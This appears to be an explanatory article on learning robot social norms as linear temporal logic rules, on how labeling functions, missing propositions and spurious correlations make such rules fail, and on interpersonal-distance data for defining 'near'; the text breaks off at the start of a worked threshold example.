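# When the words in a learned norm rule fail to match the world: fixed propositions, labeling functions and their errors

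## What a learned norm rule says and what decides when it applies

Social norms are the mostly unwritten rules about how to behave around other people, such as slowing down in a crowded corridor or not talking over a conversation. Researchers want robots in offices, hospitals and homes to follow these norms. In one line of work, an algorithm infers the norms from records of good behavior and writes them as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 to state what a computer program should do over time. LTL formulas can be short, and a person who knows a handful of symbols can read them.

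A large part of the case for the approach is that people can read a learned formula, dispute it and correct it. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Scheutz and Little object that such learners never abstract a normative principle that they could reason with or cite. But a formula uses words such as "near" and "talking", and something outside the formula has to decide, moment by moment, whether a person is near and whether anyone is talking. If those decisions are wrong, even a rule that is exactly what its designers wanted can produce the wrong behavior.

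### From a situation to a label

A proposition is a statement that is true or false at a given moment. Before learning starts, designers choose a vocabulary, AP (for "atomic propositions"), which *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) defines as a finite set of propositions for properties or events in the environment. Every rule the learner writes can use only these propositions.

The labeling function connects the vocabulary to the world. It usually has the form L: S → 2^AP, where S is the set of possible world states and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. The label of a state s, written L(s), is the set of propositions that hold in s. (Some definitions make the label depend on the last action as well.) The sequence of labels over an episode is the label trace. In a simulation, L may be a few lines of code that look up a variable. On a physical robot, it is a set of detectors,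 one for each proposition, and a detector may be a distance threshold, a trained classifier or a person watching a screen. Grounding is the link between a proposition and the situations in which it should hold, and a detector can get that link wrong.

An invented office robot will serve as the illustration throughout. Its vocabulary has four propositions:

- near: a person is near the robot
- slow: the robot is moving slowly
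- talking: people around the robot are having a conversation
- speak: the robot is speaking

Two of these concern the robot itself, which has direct access to its own wheel speed and loudspeaker. The other two concern people, and the robot must infer them from a camera and a microphone. Four propositions allow 2^4 = 16 labels. The camera may deliver millions of pixels, but at any one step a rule can depend only on which of the 16 labels was assigned.

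### Reading a rule

LTL adds operators for time to the ordinary connectives of logic (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then"). Four of these time operators matter here, each with an example from the office.

- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step. G ¬speak means that the robot never speaks.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step. F slow means that the robot slows down at some point.
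- X φ, "next": φ holds at the next step. In near → X slow, a person's being near now obliges the robot to be slow one step later.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that. (¬speak) U near means that the robot keeps quiet until somebody is near, and that somebody does at some point come near.

The original semantics of LTL assumes infinite traces, but a robot's records are finite. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, describe how the operators change. G φ now requires φ at every step from the current one through the last, F φ requires φ to hold by the last step, and X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, because there is no next step. As a result, G(F φ), which on an infinite trace means that φ keeps recurring, means only that φ holds at the final step. G(near → X slow) is false of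 every record that ends with a person near the robot, however well the robot behaved.

The office robot has two norm rules:

R1 = G(near → slow)
R2 = G(talking → ¬speak)

R1 requires the robot to move slowly whenever a person is near, and R2 forbids it to speak while people are talking. The part of each rule before the arrow is the trigger. An "if … then" statement is false only when the trigger holds and the consequence does not, so a reader can check both rules by hand on a five-step trace.

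| Step | Label | near → slow | talking → ¬speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {speak} | true | true |
| 1 | {near, slow} | true | true |
| 2 | {near, slow, talking} | true | true |
| 3 | {near, talking} | false | true |
| 4 | {slow} | true | true |

G requires "true" in every row. R1 fails because at step 3 a person was near and the robot was not slow. R2 holds because the robot kept quiet while people were talking at steps 2 and 3, and nobody was talking at steps 0, 1 and 4, when the robot could have done anything without breaking the rule. R2 would still have held if "talking" had been missing from all five labels.

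Many of the experiments on labeling errors use a related device, the reward machine, rather than LTL rules. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite-state machine that, at each step, takes in the set of currently true propositions, updates its state accordingly and outputs a reward. Its states serve as memory, so a robot can earn a reward for reaching the office only if it has already been to the coffee machine. Like R1 and R2, a reward machine has access to the world only through the labels.

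### How an algorithm finds such rules

For some years before anyone tried to learn norms in this form, designers wrote LTL formulas by hand and used a planner to find ways to satisfy them. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) address the inverse problem of finding, from a few records of a person's behavior, the formula that the person was apparently trying to satisfy. They model the world as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The learner is given this model, the propositions and the labeling function.

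A learner needs a measure of how badly a record fits a candidate formula. Simple pass or fail will not do, since it puts a demonstrator who slipped once on a level with one who ignored the rule from start to finish. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead count the fewest time steps that one would have to strike from the record for the remainder to satisfy the formula. They call this the violation cost:

Viol_φ(τ) = min over N of Σ_{t ∈ N} γ^t, where τ without the steps in N satisfies φ

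Here τ is the trajectory, N is a set of time steps to skip, and γ is a discount factor below 1, which keeps the sum finite when the trajectory is infinite. On the five-step trace above, R2 costs nothing. R1 needs one skip, step 3, so it costs γ^3, or about 0.73 if γ is 0.9. (The published method also adds an estimate for what happens after the record ends, and assumes random behavior from there on.)

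To compute the cost, the algorithm translates the formula into an automaton and runs it on the record. At each step the automaton either reads the label and moves on, which adds nothing to the cost, or stays where it is, which adds one skip. Dynamic programming finds the path with the lowest total cost. The automaton reads only L(s), never s itself, so if L is wrong about a state, no later step in the computation can detect the error.

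Low cost is not enough to make a formula interesting. The formula G ⊤ ("always, true is true") costs nothing on any record, and so would the rule that the robot must obey gravity. For this reason Kasenberg and Scheutz subtract the violation cost of a random policy, meaning an agent that picks among its available actions with equal probability. For m records the score is

Obj(φ) = Σ Viol_φ(τ_i) − m · Viol_φ(random policy)

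and the more negative it is, the better. G ⊤ scores zero, because random behavior satisfies it too. A good norm is one that the demonstrator mostly kept and that an agent acting at random would mostly break. The second objective is the length of the formula, counted in symbols, so that of two formulas with equal scores the shorter wins. Where a longer formula fits better, the method does not choose. It returns every formula that no other beats on both counts (the Pareto-efficient ones) and leaves the choice to the designer.

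Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for such formulas with genetic programming, which mutates and recombines candidates over many generations. They restricted the search to formulas beginning with G and repeated it 20 times in each of two small simulated domains.

SlimChance has two states, one good and one bad, and a single proposition, "good". The agent can try or not try, and trying has a 1 percent chance of leading to the good state. The demonstrator was pursuing G good ("always good") and tried at every step, but in two of its three records it never reached the good state. When the learner scored formulas by the states visited, it returned G ⊥ ("always, false is true"), which nothing can satisfy, in 18 of 20 runs and G good in the other two. The two formulas had the same score to seven decimal places. A second version of the objective takes into account which actions the demonstrator chose,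 and so what it could have expected to happen. With that version, G good appeared in all 20 runs.

The other domain, CleaningWorld, has 77 states and a vacuum robot with a limited battery. The demonstrator's formula was G((X vacuum) U roomClean), roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". Both versions of the objective returned G roomClean and G(F roomClean) in all 20 runs, and neither ever returned the demonstrator's formula. The search generated it but dropped it because G(F roomClean) was shorter (three symbols against five) and scored slightly better. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the shorter formulas arguably describe the behavior better, since they are simpler and lead to identical trajectories. That seems fair for this room and this robot. But the shorter formulas are less satisfactory if the goal is to find out which norm someone was following, because they leave out "vacuum",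 and a robot with another way to clean the room would be free to use it.

The three CleaningWorld records are identical, since the domain involves no chance, and each begins with five units of dirt and ends with one. The room is therefore not clean at any recorded step, yet "always clean" is among the best explanations of the robot's behavior, because an agent acting at random would have been further from satisfying it. A learned norm can thus depend on a proposition that never held in the data, and nobody could use these records to check whether the test for "roomClean" works.

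In these experiments, the labeling function came with the problem and could not make mistakes. "roomClean" was true exactly when the simulator's dirt counter was at zero, and "batteryDead" was true exactly when the battery counter was at zero. The results therefore support only the claim that the method can recover short formulas that fit the behavior when every label is right, in worlds of 2 and 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a plain reward function could have captured both tasks, and a single CleaningWorld run with the action-based objective took about nine hours.

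Their next paper has an example closer to a real norm. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, imagine a care robot that should help a patient from the moment the patient consents until the patient withdraws consent, and not otherwise. The robot has to remember the last signal, which is not part of the current state. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, could not manage this: in 500 simulated trials the resulting robot did the wrong thing at 30 to 70 percent of time steps. LTL can express the norm, in part as

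G(consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn))

although Kasenberg and colleagues did not run their own learner on it and expected that it would take a long time to find a formula so complex. The formula also needs careful reading. Because of U, it requires that the patient withdraw consent at some point. In the simulation signals keep arriving forever and this does no harm, but in a finite record a patient who is content to the end would count as a violation.

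The same paper raises the objection that norm inference relies on ready-made propositions that encode the morally relevant signals, and concedes that "this assumption may not be well-founded in reality". Kasenberg and colleagues add, correctly, that inverse reinforcement learning tends to depend on ready-made features in much the same way, but this does not make the problem smaller.

Later methods search faster and mostly keep the assumption. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, look for a formula that separates desirable executions of a system from undesirable ones. One version of their method uses a SAT solver, a program that finds truth values satisfying a logical formula. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) covers prohibitions ("Don't empty the apple orchard") and obligations with a deadline, again using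 predicates that the language already contains. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, observe that earlier work primarily allowed for mislabeled traces, such as a good one marked as bad, and assumed that the contents of each trace were correct. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, report that most methods for learning reward machines likewise assume a perfect labeling function, and that errors in detecting events lead them to learn incorrect machines. An exception is *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), which treats both the machine and the labeling function as unknown.

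### Three faults in the office

Outside the simulator, the office robot's rules can fail in three ways while the formulas themselves stay as they were.

A label can be wrong. If the detector for "near" mistakes a coat stand for a person, the robot creeps past the stand every morning, and people can see that something is off. The error is harder to notice while the robot is still learning. If a human operator drives it past the stand at normal speed for three steps, those steps are recorded with "near" but without "slow", and R1 incurs a violation cost of three skips even though nobody did anything wrong. With enough of these errors in the data, the learner may settle on a different rule. Failing to detect a real person is more dangerous, because the robot can then pass them at full speed without violating R1.

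The vocabulary may lack a proposition that a rule needs. Two colleagues are talking in the corridor and are about to step into a spill. The robot ought to interrupt them, but R2 forbids it. A sensible designer would want an exception, something like G((talking ∧ ¬hazard) → ¬speak), but the vocabulary has no "hazard". The label is {near, slow, talking} whether the floor is wet or dry, and the truth of an LTL formula depends only on the label trace. Every formula over these four propositions, however long, therefore has the same truth value in both cases. Neither more data nor a better search can change that. If people in the records call out warnings, the learner can only count those steps as violations of R2.

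A detector error, like the one with the coat stand, can also keep a rule from ever applying. Suppose the detector for "talking" listens for voices, and the two colleagues are deaf and use sign language. Their conversation produces no "talking" label, so the robot talks over it, and R2 is true at every step. In an office where everybody signs, R2 would be true of every trace no matter what the robot did, which program verifiers call vacuity. Unlike in the coat stand case, the record contains no odd behavior or violation that would lead anyone to look for the error.

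This last fault has occurred in video calls. Conference software identifies the current speaker by voice activity, and *On the Importance of Signer Overlap for Sign Language Detection* (2023) points out that people who use sign language therefore remain hidden when they start to sign. *Real-Time Sign Language Detection using Human Pose Estimation* (2020) had already described how signers fail to "get the floor", so that others either ignore them or have to keep checking whether someone has started signing. It proposes a separate detector that uses body pose to decide frame by frame whether a person is signing, with an accuracy of 87 to 91 percent depending on the input.

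## Choosing the propositions and testing whether they are enough

A better detector would make the rule about conversations work for people who sign, but it would not help with the spill in the corridor, because the office robot has no hazard proposition for a detector to evaluate. Designers choose the propositions before they know which rules the learner will need, so they will probably leave some out. If they have a set of judged episodes, they can use it to find some of the omissions before deploying the robot.

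### Episodes that no rule can tell apart

Suppose people watch recordings of the robot and judge each episode acceptable or unacceptable. If they accept one episode and reject another with the same label trace, no formula over the vocabulary can match both judgments.

The proof starts with the shortest formulas, which are single propositions. Whether "near" holds at step 3 depends only on whether the label at step 3 contains "near", and that label is the same in both episodes. Longer formulas combine shorter ones using connectives and time operators. The truth of ¬φ or φ ∧ ψ at a step depends only on the truth of its parts at that step. The truth of X φ, F φ, G φ or φ U ψ depends only on the truth of its parts at the current and later steps, and on where the trace ends. So if the parts have the same truth values in both episodes at every step, the whole formula does too. Every formula is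 built from single propositions with finitely many connectives and operators, so every formula has the same truth value in both episodes.

This argument also applies beyond LTL. A reward machine, or a neural network that reads only the labels, would get the same input both times and so give the same output.

With many judged episodes, the argument yields a number. Sort the episodes into groups with identical label traces. A rule must give a whole group one verdict, so the best it can do is to side with the majority and get the minority wrong. If group g has a_g acceptable and u_g unacceptable episodes, and there are n episodes in all, then the lowest possible error rate is

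floor = (1/n) · Σ_g min(a_g, u_g)

For any finite set of records, some formula reaches this floor. A formula can describe a single trace exactly by stating its label at every step, linking the steps with X, and ending with ¬X ⊤, which is true only at the last step. An "or" of the descriptions of all groups whose majority is acceptable then reaches the floor. This formula would be hard to read, but because it exists, a search can in principle keep improving until it reaches the floor.

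Take 100 short episodes from the office, which fall into three groups.

| What the label trace contains | Episodes | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unavoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot passes a person slowly; nobody is talking | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot passes slowly and speaks while people are talking | 30 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| The robot passes slowly and silently while people are talking | 20 | 17 | 3 | 3 |

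The floor is (0 + 6 + 3)/100, or 9 percent. R1 and R2 together make exactly these nine errors, so no rule over the four propositions can make fewer.

In the six acceptable interruptions, the robot was warning people about a hazard. If the designers add "hazard" to the vocabulary and it holds in those six episodes and no others, the group of 30 splits into 24 unacceptable episodes and 6 acceptable ones. With no minority in either part, the floor drops to 3 percent. Together, R1 and the rule G((talking ∧ ¬hazard) → ¬speak) reach that floor.

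The drop would be smaller if "hazard" also held in some of the bad interruptions, for example if in two of the 24 the robot was announcing the lunch menu next to a spill. Six of the episodes with a hazard would then be acceptable and two unacceptable, and the floor would be 5 percent. To remove those two errors, the designers would need another proposition for whether the robot's words are a warning.

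The three rejected episodes in the last row have several possible explanations. The robot may have been blocking a doorway, in which case the vocabulary has another gap. The judges may have been inconsistent, or a detector may have produced the wrong label and put an episode in the wrong group. Showing the same recordings to other judges helps to distinguish these explanations, because if people disagree about a single recording, no new proposition will resolve their disagreement.

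The floor also counts all errors equally, which the designers may not want. If suppressing a warning is ten times as bad as interrupting a conversation, then forbidding speech in the group of 30 gives a weighted error of 6 × 10 = 60, while allowing it gives 24. The best available rule would then let the robot interrupt people at any time, so the missing proposition does more harm here than the 9 percent figure suggests.

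Finally, the floor describes only the sample, which can easily miss a rare exception. The judges found all 50 episodes in the first row acceptable, but if 5.8 percent of such episodes were unacceptable, a sample of 50 would still contain no unacceptable ones 5 percent of the time.

### Long records

The 100 episodes conveniently had only three distinct label traces. With 16 possible labels, there are 16^5, or about a million, different five-step traces. A one-minute recording with ten labels per second has 600 steps. Two such recordings will almost never match, because they differ if one person stands near the robot for even a tenth of a second longer than another.

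Once every trace is unique, each group contains one episode, so no group has a minority. The floor is then zero even if the vocabulary is poor, and the formula that reaches it has only memorized the records.

Adding propositions makes this worse. Splitting a group can never raise the floor, because min(a₁ + a₂, u₁ + u₂) is at least min(a₁, u₁) + min(a₂, u₂). Suppose the designers add a proposition for whether a ceiling lamp is lit, and the lamp flickers at random. Over five steps it can produce 2^5 = 32 patterns, more than the 30 episodes in the group. Most of the warnings would end up alone or nearly alone, and the floor would fall even though no one had learned anything about norms. One safeguard is to take the majority verdict for each trace from half of the episodes and apply it to the other half. The "hazard" proposition would keep most of its benefit in the second half, but the lamp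 proposition would not, because most of its traces there would be new.

The comparison becomes useful again if the designers restrict what a rule may depend on. Rules such as R1 and R2 apply to one step at a time, so whether an episode satisfies them depends only on which labels occur in it, regardless of order or number. For these rules, the designers can treat two episodes with the same set of labels as identical, even if their lengths differ. If the judges also mark the moment at which something went wrong, the designers can compare short windows instead of whole episodes. There are 16 possible windows of one step, 256 of two steps and 4,096 of three, so the same window will occur repeatedly with different verdicts if a proposition is missing. Rules without X cannot count steps, so for them the designers can also shorten any run of identical labels to a single label.

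Short windows can raise false alarms about norms that involve memory. The care robot should help only while the patient consents, but the patient's last signal may have come an hour ago, before the window starts. Two windows with the same labels can then require opposite verdicts, even though "consentGiven" and "consentWithdrawn" are both in the vocabulary. The designers could lengthen the window or add a proposition for "consent is in force". The added proposition would put the memory in the label instead of the formula.

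They can also limit the size of the formula. There are finitely many formulas with, say, at most eight symbols, so they can calculate the lowest error that any rule of that size can achieve. That error may be high because a proposition is missing or because eight symbols are too few. Repeating the calculation with limits of nine and ten symbols, and testing the best formulas on new episodes, gives some indication of which it is. If the error barely falls as the limit rises, that is a reason to suspect that a proposition is missing.

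### What the learner uses instead

A learner that lacks the right proposition still returns the best rule it can express, with no warning that anything is missing. That rule often relies on something that happened to occur with the missing feature.

Suppose the designers gave the office robot a fifth proposition, but it was "evening" (the time is after six) because they thought that people might mind interruptions less after hours. Cleaners mop the floors in the evening, so all six warnings in the records come from evenings, and all 24 unwelcome interruptions come from the daytime. The floor is 3 percent, exactly as it was with "hazard". The learner returns

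G((talking ∧ ¬evening) → ¬speak)

which fits the records as well as the right rule would. Then a pipe leaks at eleven in the morning, and the robot keeps quiet while two people walk into the water. In the evening it is free to talk over everybody.

A low floor therefore means only that the vocabulary separates the episodes people have judged so far. To test "evening", the designers need episodes in which the correlation fails, which they can stage. A warning about a daytime spill would have the same label trace as an ordinary daytime interruption but a different verdict, so the floor would rise again.

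A learner can also mistake an accidental regularity for a norm when its vocabulary includes every proposition it needs. In the simulated community of *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, agents pick apples and are supposed to clean a river when it gets dirty. The learner sometimes made this mistake, concluding, for example, that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty. The experienced agents had no such norm. They cleaned the river so regularly that it rarely got that dirty, and the learner mistook the lack of movement in those conditions for obedience.

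*Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (Baert, 2025) gives a similar example from traffic. If the light was green in every recorded trip, no car ever stood in front of a red one, and a learner could infer that standing in front of a red light is forbidden. More trips would eventually include a driver stopping at a red light, which would correct the mistake unless the vocabulary had no proposition for the light's color.

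### "Grue" and the simplest rule

Norm learners often prefer simple rules. Kasenberg and Scheutz, for instance, counted the symbols in each formula and preferred the shorter of two that fit equally well. Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), is a reason to doubt that this preference would take care of such cases.

Goodman coined the word "grue" for anything that is either examined before some future date t and green, or not examined before t and blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colors for emeralds first examined after t.

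Whether "green" or "grue" gives the simpler hypothesis depends on which words a language starts with. In English, "grue" seems artificial because its definition includes a date. Goodman answered this objection by defining "bleen" as blue if examined before t and otherwise green. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" needs the date, because a green thing is grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen.

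The length of a norm rule depends on the vocabulary in just this way. If the office robot has "talking", "hazard" and "evening", the right rule and the wrong one both have eight symbols (leaving out the brackets):

G((talking ∧ ¬hazard) → ¬speak)
G((talking ∧ ¬evening) → ¬speak)

Now suppose the designers include a proposition "meeting", which holds when people are talking and it is not evening. The wrong rule becomes G(meeting → ¬speak), with five symbols, and the learner picks it. If they had instead included "chat", which holds when people are talking and there is no hazard, the right rule would have five symbols and the learner would pick that one. The records are the same in both cases, so the designers decided the outcome, perhaps without noticing, when they chose which combination to name.

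Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" predicates, meaning those that people have long used successfully in predictions, such as "green" rather than "grue". For norms, this suggests starting with the words people use when they explain or dispute a verdict ("it was an emergency", "they were in the middle of a conversation"). This rule of thumb makes "hazard" more likely than "evening" to get on the list, though an entrenched word can still be the wrong one.

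### What recent learners receive, and from whom

Published norm learners differ a good deal in how they search. They differ less in where their propositions come from.

*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) describes a learner that watches norm-following shoppers in a simulated supermarket. The learner first classifies single actions. If every shopper in a given state took the same action, it treats that action as obligatory. If shoppers took different actions, it treats each of those as permitted, and it treats any action that nobody took as forbidden until it gets evidence to the contrary.

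For the task of fetching a basket, the state was only the shopper's position on a 19-by-23 grid. Scheutz and Little took the 1,000 demonstrations from an agent they had trained with penalties for violating norms. Excluding walls and goals, 278 of the 349 cells received an obligatory action. A second agent that had to obey these constraints could fetch the basket almost every time from the start, while an unconstrained one needed around 1,500 practice episodes to do the same.

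Most of those 278 "obligations" presumably just describe good routes to the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that the learner may mistake the best action for a required one, and that rules about particular cells do not transfer easily to a store with a different layout. The simulator checks twelve norms, including one against coming too close to another shopper. But the state contained only the shopper's own position, so no rule in this task could depend on where anyone else stood, and a rule like R1 could not be expressed.

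The method for more general norms uses propositions. It looks for places that all the recorded shoppers visited, in order, and checks which propositions changed between one shared place and the next. Each change becomes a hypothesis of the form FO(p), meaning that p is obligatory at some point in the task. If nothing changed, the method moves on to the next pair of places.

Scheutz and Little tried this on two complete shopping trips with different shopping lists. The shoppers had no basket when they reached one shared cell and had one after leaving it, so the learner produced FO holds(agent, basket). By the next shared cell, one basket contained chicken and the other contained lettuce, so it produced FO ¬empty(basket). From two further changes it derived the obligations to pay and to be at the exit. Together, the four obligations require a shopper to get a basket, put something in it, pay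 and leave.

This is a sensible summary of shopping, though two trips are very little evidence. It also depends heavily on the propositions in the state description. The trips agree about the food only because the description included a proposition for "empty". With separate propositions for "contains chicken" and "contains lettuce", the trips would have had no change to the food in common. If the description had lacked "paid" but included "at the checkout", the learner would have made going to the checkout the obligation, because both shoppers went there, and a robot could satisfy that without paying. Scheutz and Little mention that an agent could learn its propositions from observation, but in the experiment the simulator provided them.

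Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, learned traffic norms from simulated cars. Their method looks for a move that a driver unaware of the norms would probably make but no recorded driver made, and marks it as forbidden. A rule-learning program then generalizes from the forbidden and observed moves, and the cycle repeats. Baert, whose doctoral thesis reprints the paper, states that the background knowledge and the space of possible rules were "manually engineered". The translation from positions and actions into predicates such as onRoad, beforeJunction and carOnTheRight was also engineered by hand.

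At an intersection where cars from the right have priority, the learner correctly found that a car must stand still when carOnTheRight is true. The rule is readable and came from the data, but somebody who didn't know about priority to the right would have had little reason to define carOnTheRight. The designers had already picked out the morally relevant fact, and the learner had to connect it with stopping.

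The apple-picking experiment had the most explicit list. Its designers listed 68 candidate norms, built from a few predicates and numerical thresholds, such as seven levels of dirt in the river. These candidates included all five norms that the experienced agents followed.

An older proposal, *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020), takes its vocabulary from a plan library. A newcomer compares what others do with the alternative plans that would have reached the same goal. Tasks and states that everyone avoids may be forbidden. The norms can mention only the tasks in the library and the states those tasks pass through, and Oren and Meneguzzi assume that all agents share the library. Their introduction lists the lack of a shared ontology among the difficulties newcomers face, so the assumption removes part of the problem that motivated the method.

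| Learner | Vocabulary | Who supplies it | Example of a norm it can state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheutz and Little | Grid position; propositions about the shopper, such as holding a basket or having paid | The simulator's state description | At some point the shopper must have a basket |
| Baert and colleagues | Predicates for roads, junctions, traffic lights and cars on the right | The researchers, by hand, for each environment | Stand still if there is a car on the right |
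| *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* | 68 finished candidates made from predicates and thresholds | The researchers, by enumeration | Cleaners must clean the river within 20 steps once it is over 30 percent dirty |
| Oren and Meneguzzi | Tasks in a plan library and the states they pass through | Whoever wrote the library, which all agents share | Do not pass through London when travelling |

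In each case someone supplied the relevant propositions beforehand, and the reported successes show what a learner can do with them. None of these experiments removed a needed proposition to see what the learner would put in its place.

A language model can state a norm in ordinary English, without a fixed list of propositions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated communities with arbitrary hidden norms, such as which door to use or how to queue. The model could watch the other agents for 200 steps, see who received a penalty, and keep a written belief about the norm. In later episodes the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation 55.3 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 44.0 percent of the time, but 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the norm.

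Free wording removes the limit on what a norm can mention, but the models in these tests drew poor inferences from the evidence. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must stay more than six cells away from members of other groups. Other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this belief and drew no penalty, but the model gave it up only after being penalized itself. A learner that counts violations of a candidate rule would have dropped the idea much sooner. The norms were arbitrary by design, so the results may be weak evidence about norms with an obvious purpose, such as warning people about a spill.

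### Few propositions or many

The usual argument for a small vocabulary is that a larger one makes the search for rules slower. Consider only rules of the form G(trigger → consequence), where the trigger may contain each proposition, its negation or neither, and the consequence is one proposition or its negation. With k propositions there are 3^k · 2k such rules, some of them trivial, which comes to 648 for 4 propositions, about 1.2 million for 10 and about 139 billion for 20. Allowing general temporal formulas makes the space larger still. *ILCL* (2025), which learns temporal constraints without fixed templates, uses a genetic algorithm to search a space that its abstract describes as "combinatorially large". In the traffic experiments, Baert found that the rule-learning step took most of the running time, and concluded that the method will scale only if the hypothesis space stays limited.

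More candidates also mean more rules that fit by luck. Suppose there are 20 judged episodes and an irrelevant rule has a one-half chance of agreeing with each verdict. Its chance of agreeing with all 20 is about one in a million. Such a match would be unlikely among 648 rules, but among 139 billion, about 133,000 irrelevant rules would match every verdict.

In the apple-picking community with five norms in force, the learner found 83 percent of them by the end of an episode, but only 32 percent of the norms it adopted were real. With one norm in force, only 6 percent were real. This was partly because many candidates overlapped (a river that is over 40 percent dirty is also over 30 percent dirty), and the learner evaluated each one as if it were the only norm. In a separate run that began without any norms, "don't move if you are looking east" was among the ten that arose most often. It could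 become a norm because the designers had included gaze direction in the vocabulary. They did not try a shorter list of propositions, so we can't tell how many of the false norms it would have prevented.

More episodes weaken the argument from luck, though, because each one halves the number of worthless rules that survive. With 40 episodes instead of 20, the expected number among 139 billion would be about 0.13. Correlations like the one between spills and evenings are much harder to remove than chance agreement, because new records from the same office will probably contain them too, and a small vocabulary gives no protection against them. The learner needs "hazard" in its vocabulary to represent the right rule, however many episodes it sees, and once "hazard" is included, one staged episode may be enough to select that rule.

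Readability doesn't clearly favor small vocabularies either. People can check four definitions more easily than forty, but a larger vocabulary can shorten the list of rules if it includes the right propositions. At the intersection with traffic lights, Baert and colleagues obtained 13 rules. Eight of them forbid particular ways of driving off the road, such as going north from the road on the west side, and four each forbid passing a red light from one direction. A proposition for "this move leaves the road" and another for "the light ahead is red" would reduce those twelve rules to two.

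It seems better to include a doubtful proposition than to leave it out, as long as there are enough varied episodes to reject it. Designers can start with the words judges use to explain their verdicts, compute the floor on short windows, and watch the recordings of the minority verdicts to see what the labels missed. Each proposition they add will need its own test. Nobody has a test for "hazard" as simple as checking a clock for "evening", and that simplicity is one reason propositions like "evening" get into vocabularies so easily.

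## Turning "near a person" and "interrupting" into tests

The designers only have to pick a starting hour to define "evening". They define "near" by picking a distance and the two points between which the robot measures it, and "slow" by picking a speed. R1 looks the same whatever they pick, so the formula doesn't show how close the robot will come before it slows down.

### How close is near

Many designers start from the four zones around a person that the anthropologist Edward T. Hall described in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966): intimate (up to 46 cm), personal (46 to 122 cm), social (122 to 210 cm) and public (over 210 cm). Hall expected the distances to differ between cultures, and much of the early support for his theory was anecdotal.

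*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) provides better data, from 8,943 people in 42 countries. Participants saw two drawn figures with a scale of 0 to 220 cm between them, imagined being one figure, and marked where the other should stop for a comfortable conversation. They did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and someone close to them. The average distance for strangers ranged from about 80 cm in Argentina to about 140 cm in Romania (Jarrett, 2017, *You’re in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world*). Saudi respondents wanted more distance from people close to them than Argentines wanted from strangers (Quartz, *Researchers quantified how close is too close to get to another person*).

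People within one country differ about as much. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* reports that the 614 Croatians in the survey preferred an average distance of 109 cm from strangers, with a standard deviation of 29 cm. If their answers were roughly normally distributed, about a third of them preferred less than 80 cm or more than 138 cm.

The paper's world average is unreliable for a designer who wants a single figure. Sorokowska and colleagues give 31.9 cm as the mean for close persons, which is below the lowest country average that Jarrett reports, about 40 cm. The figure matches the intercept of their regression model, as do the "means" for strangers and acquaintances, so it was probably included by mistake.

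Preferred distances also change over time. *COVID-19 and Social Distancing* (2024) compared nearly 14,000 answers from before the pandemic and from mid-2021, and found that preferred distances had grown by 54 percent. *Physical distancing and the perception of interpersonal distance in the COVID-19 crisis* (Welsch, Wessels and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 136 Germans repeatedly during 2020 and found that their preferred distance varied with the infection rate.

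These people all described how close they would let another human come. *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026) measured how close people actually let a robot come. A humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walked toward 41 seated participants at 0.4 m/s, and each participant pressed a button to stop it at the closest distance that felt comfortable. The robot held its arms in one of four postures, from hanging down to stretched 45 cm forward. With the arms down, 80 percent of participants let it come to 88 cm or closer. With the arms stretched out, the corresponding distance was 147 cm.

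Measuring from the hand instead of the robot's center doesn't fix this. Subtracting the 45 cm of arm from 147 cm leaves 102 cm, which is still more than 88 cm. For the average participant, though, subtracting 45 cm is too much, because stretching the arms out increased the mean stopping distance by only 31 to 36 cm.

Speed matters as well. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 volunteers walk toward a robot in a hallway and rate their comfort from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.04 when the robot moved at 1.4 m/s and 3.56 at 2.8 m/s. Comfort was moderately related to the smallest distance between person and robot, about as strongly as to speed. It was slightly more strongly related to the projected time to collision, which is how soon the two would collide if both kept the same speed and direction.

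### The same approaches at two thresholds

Suppose the office robot has arms, and its designers are deciding between 88 and 147 cm as the threshold for "near a person". They have four recordings of it approaching somebody, each giving the distance in centimeters at five steps.

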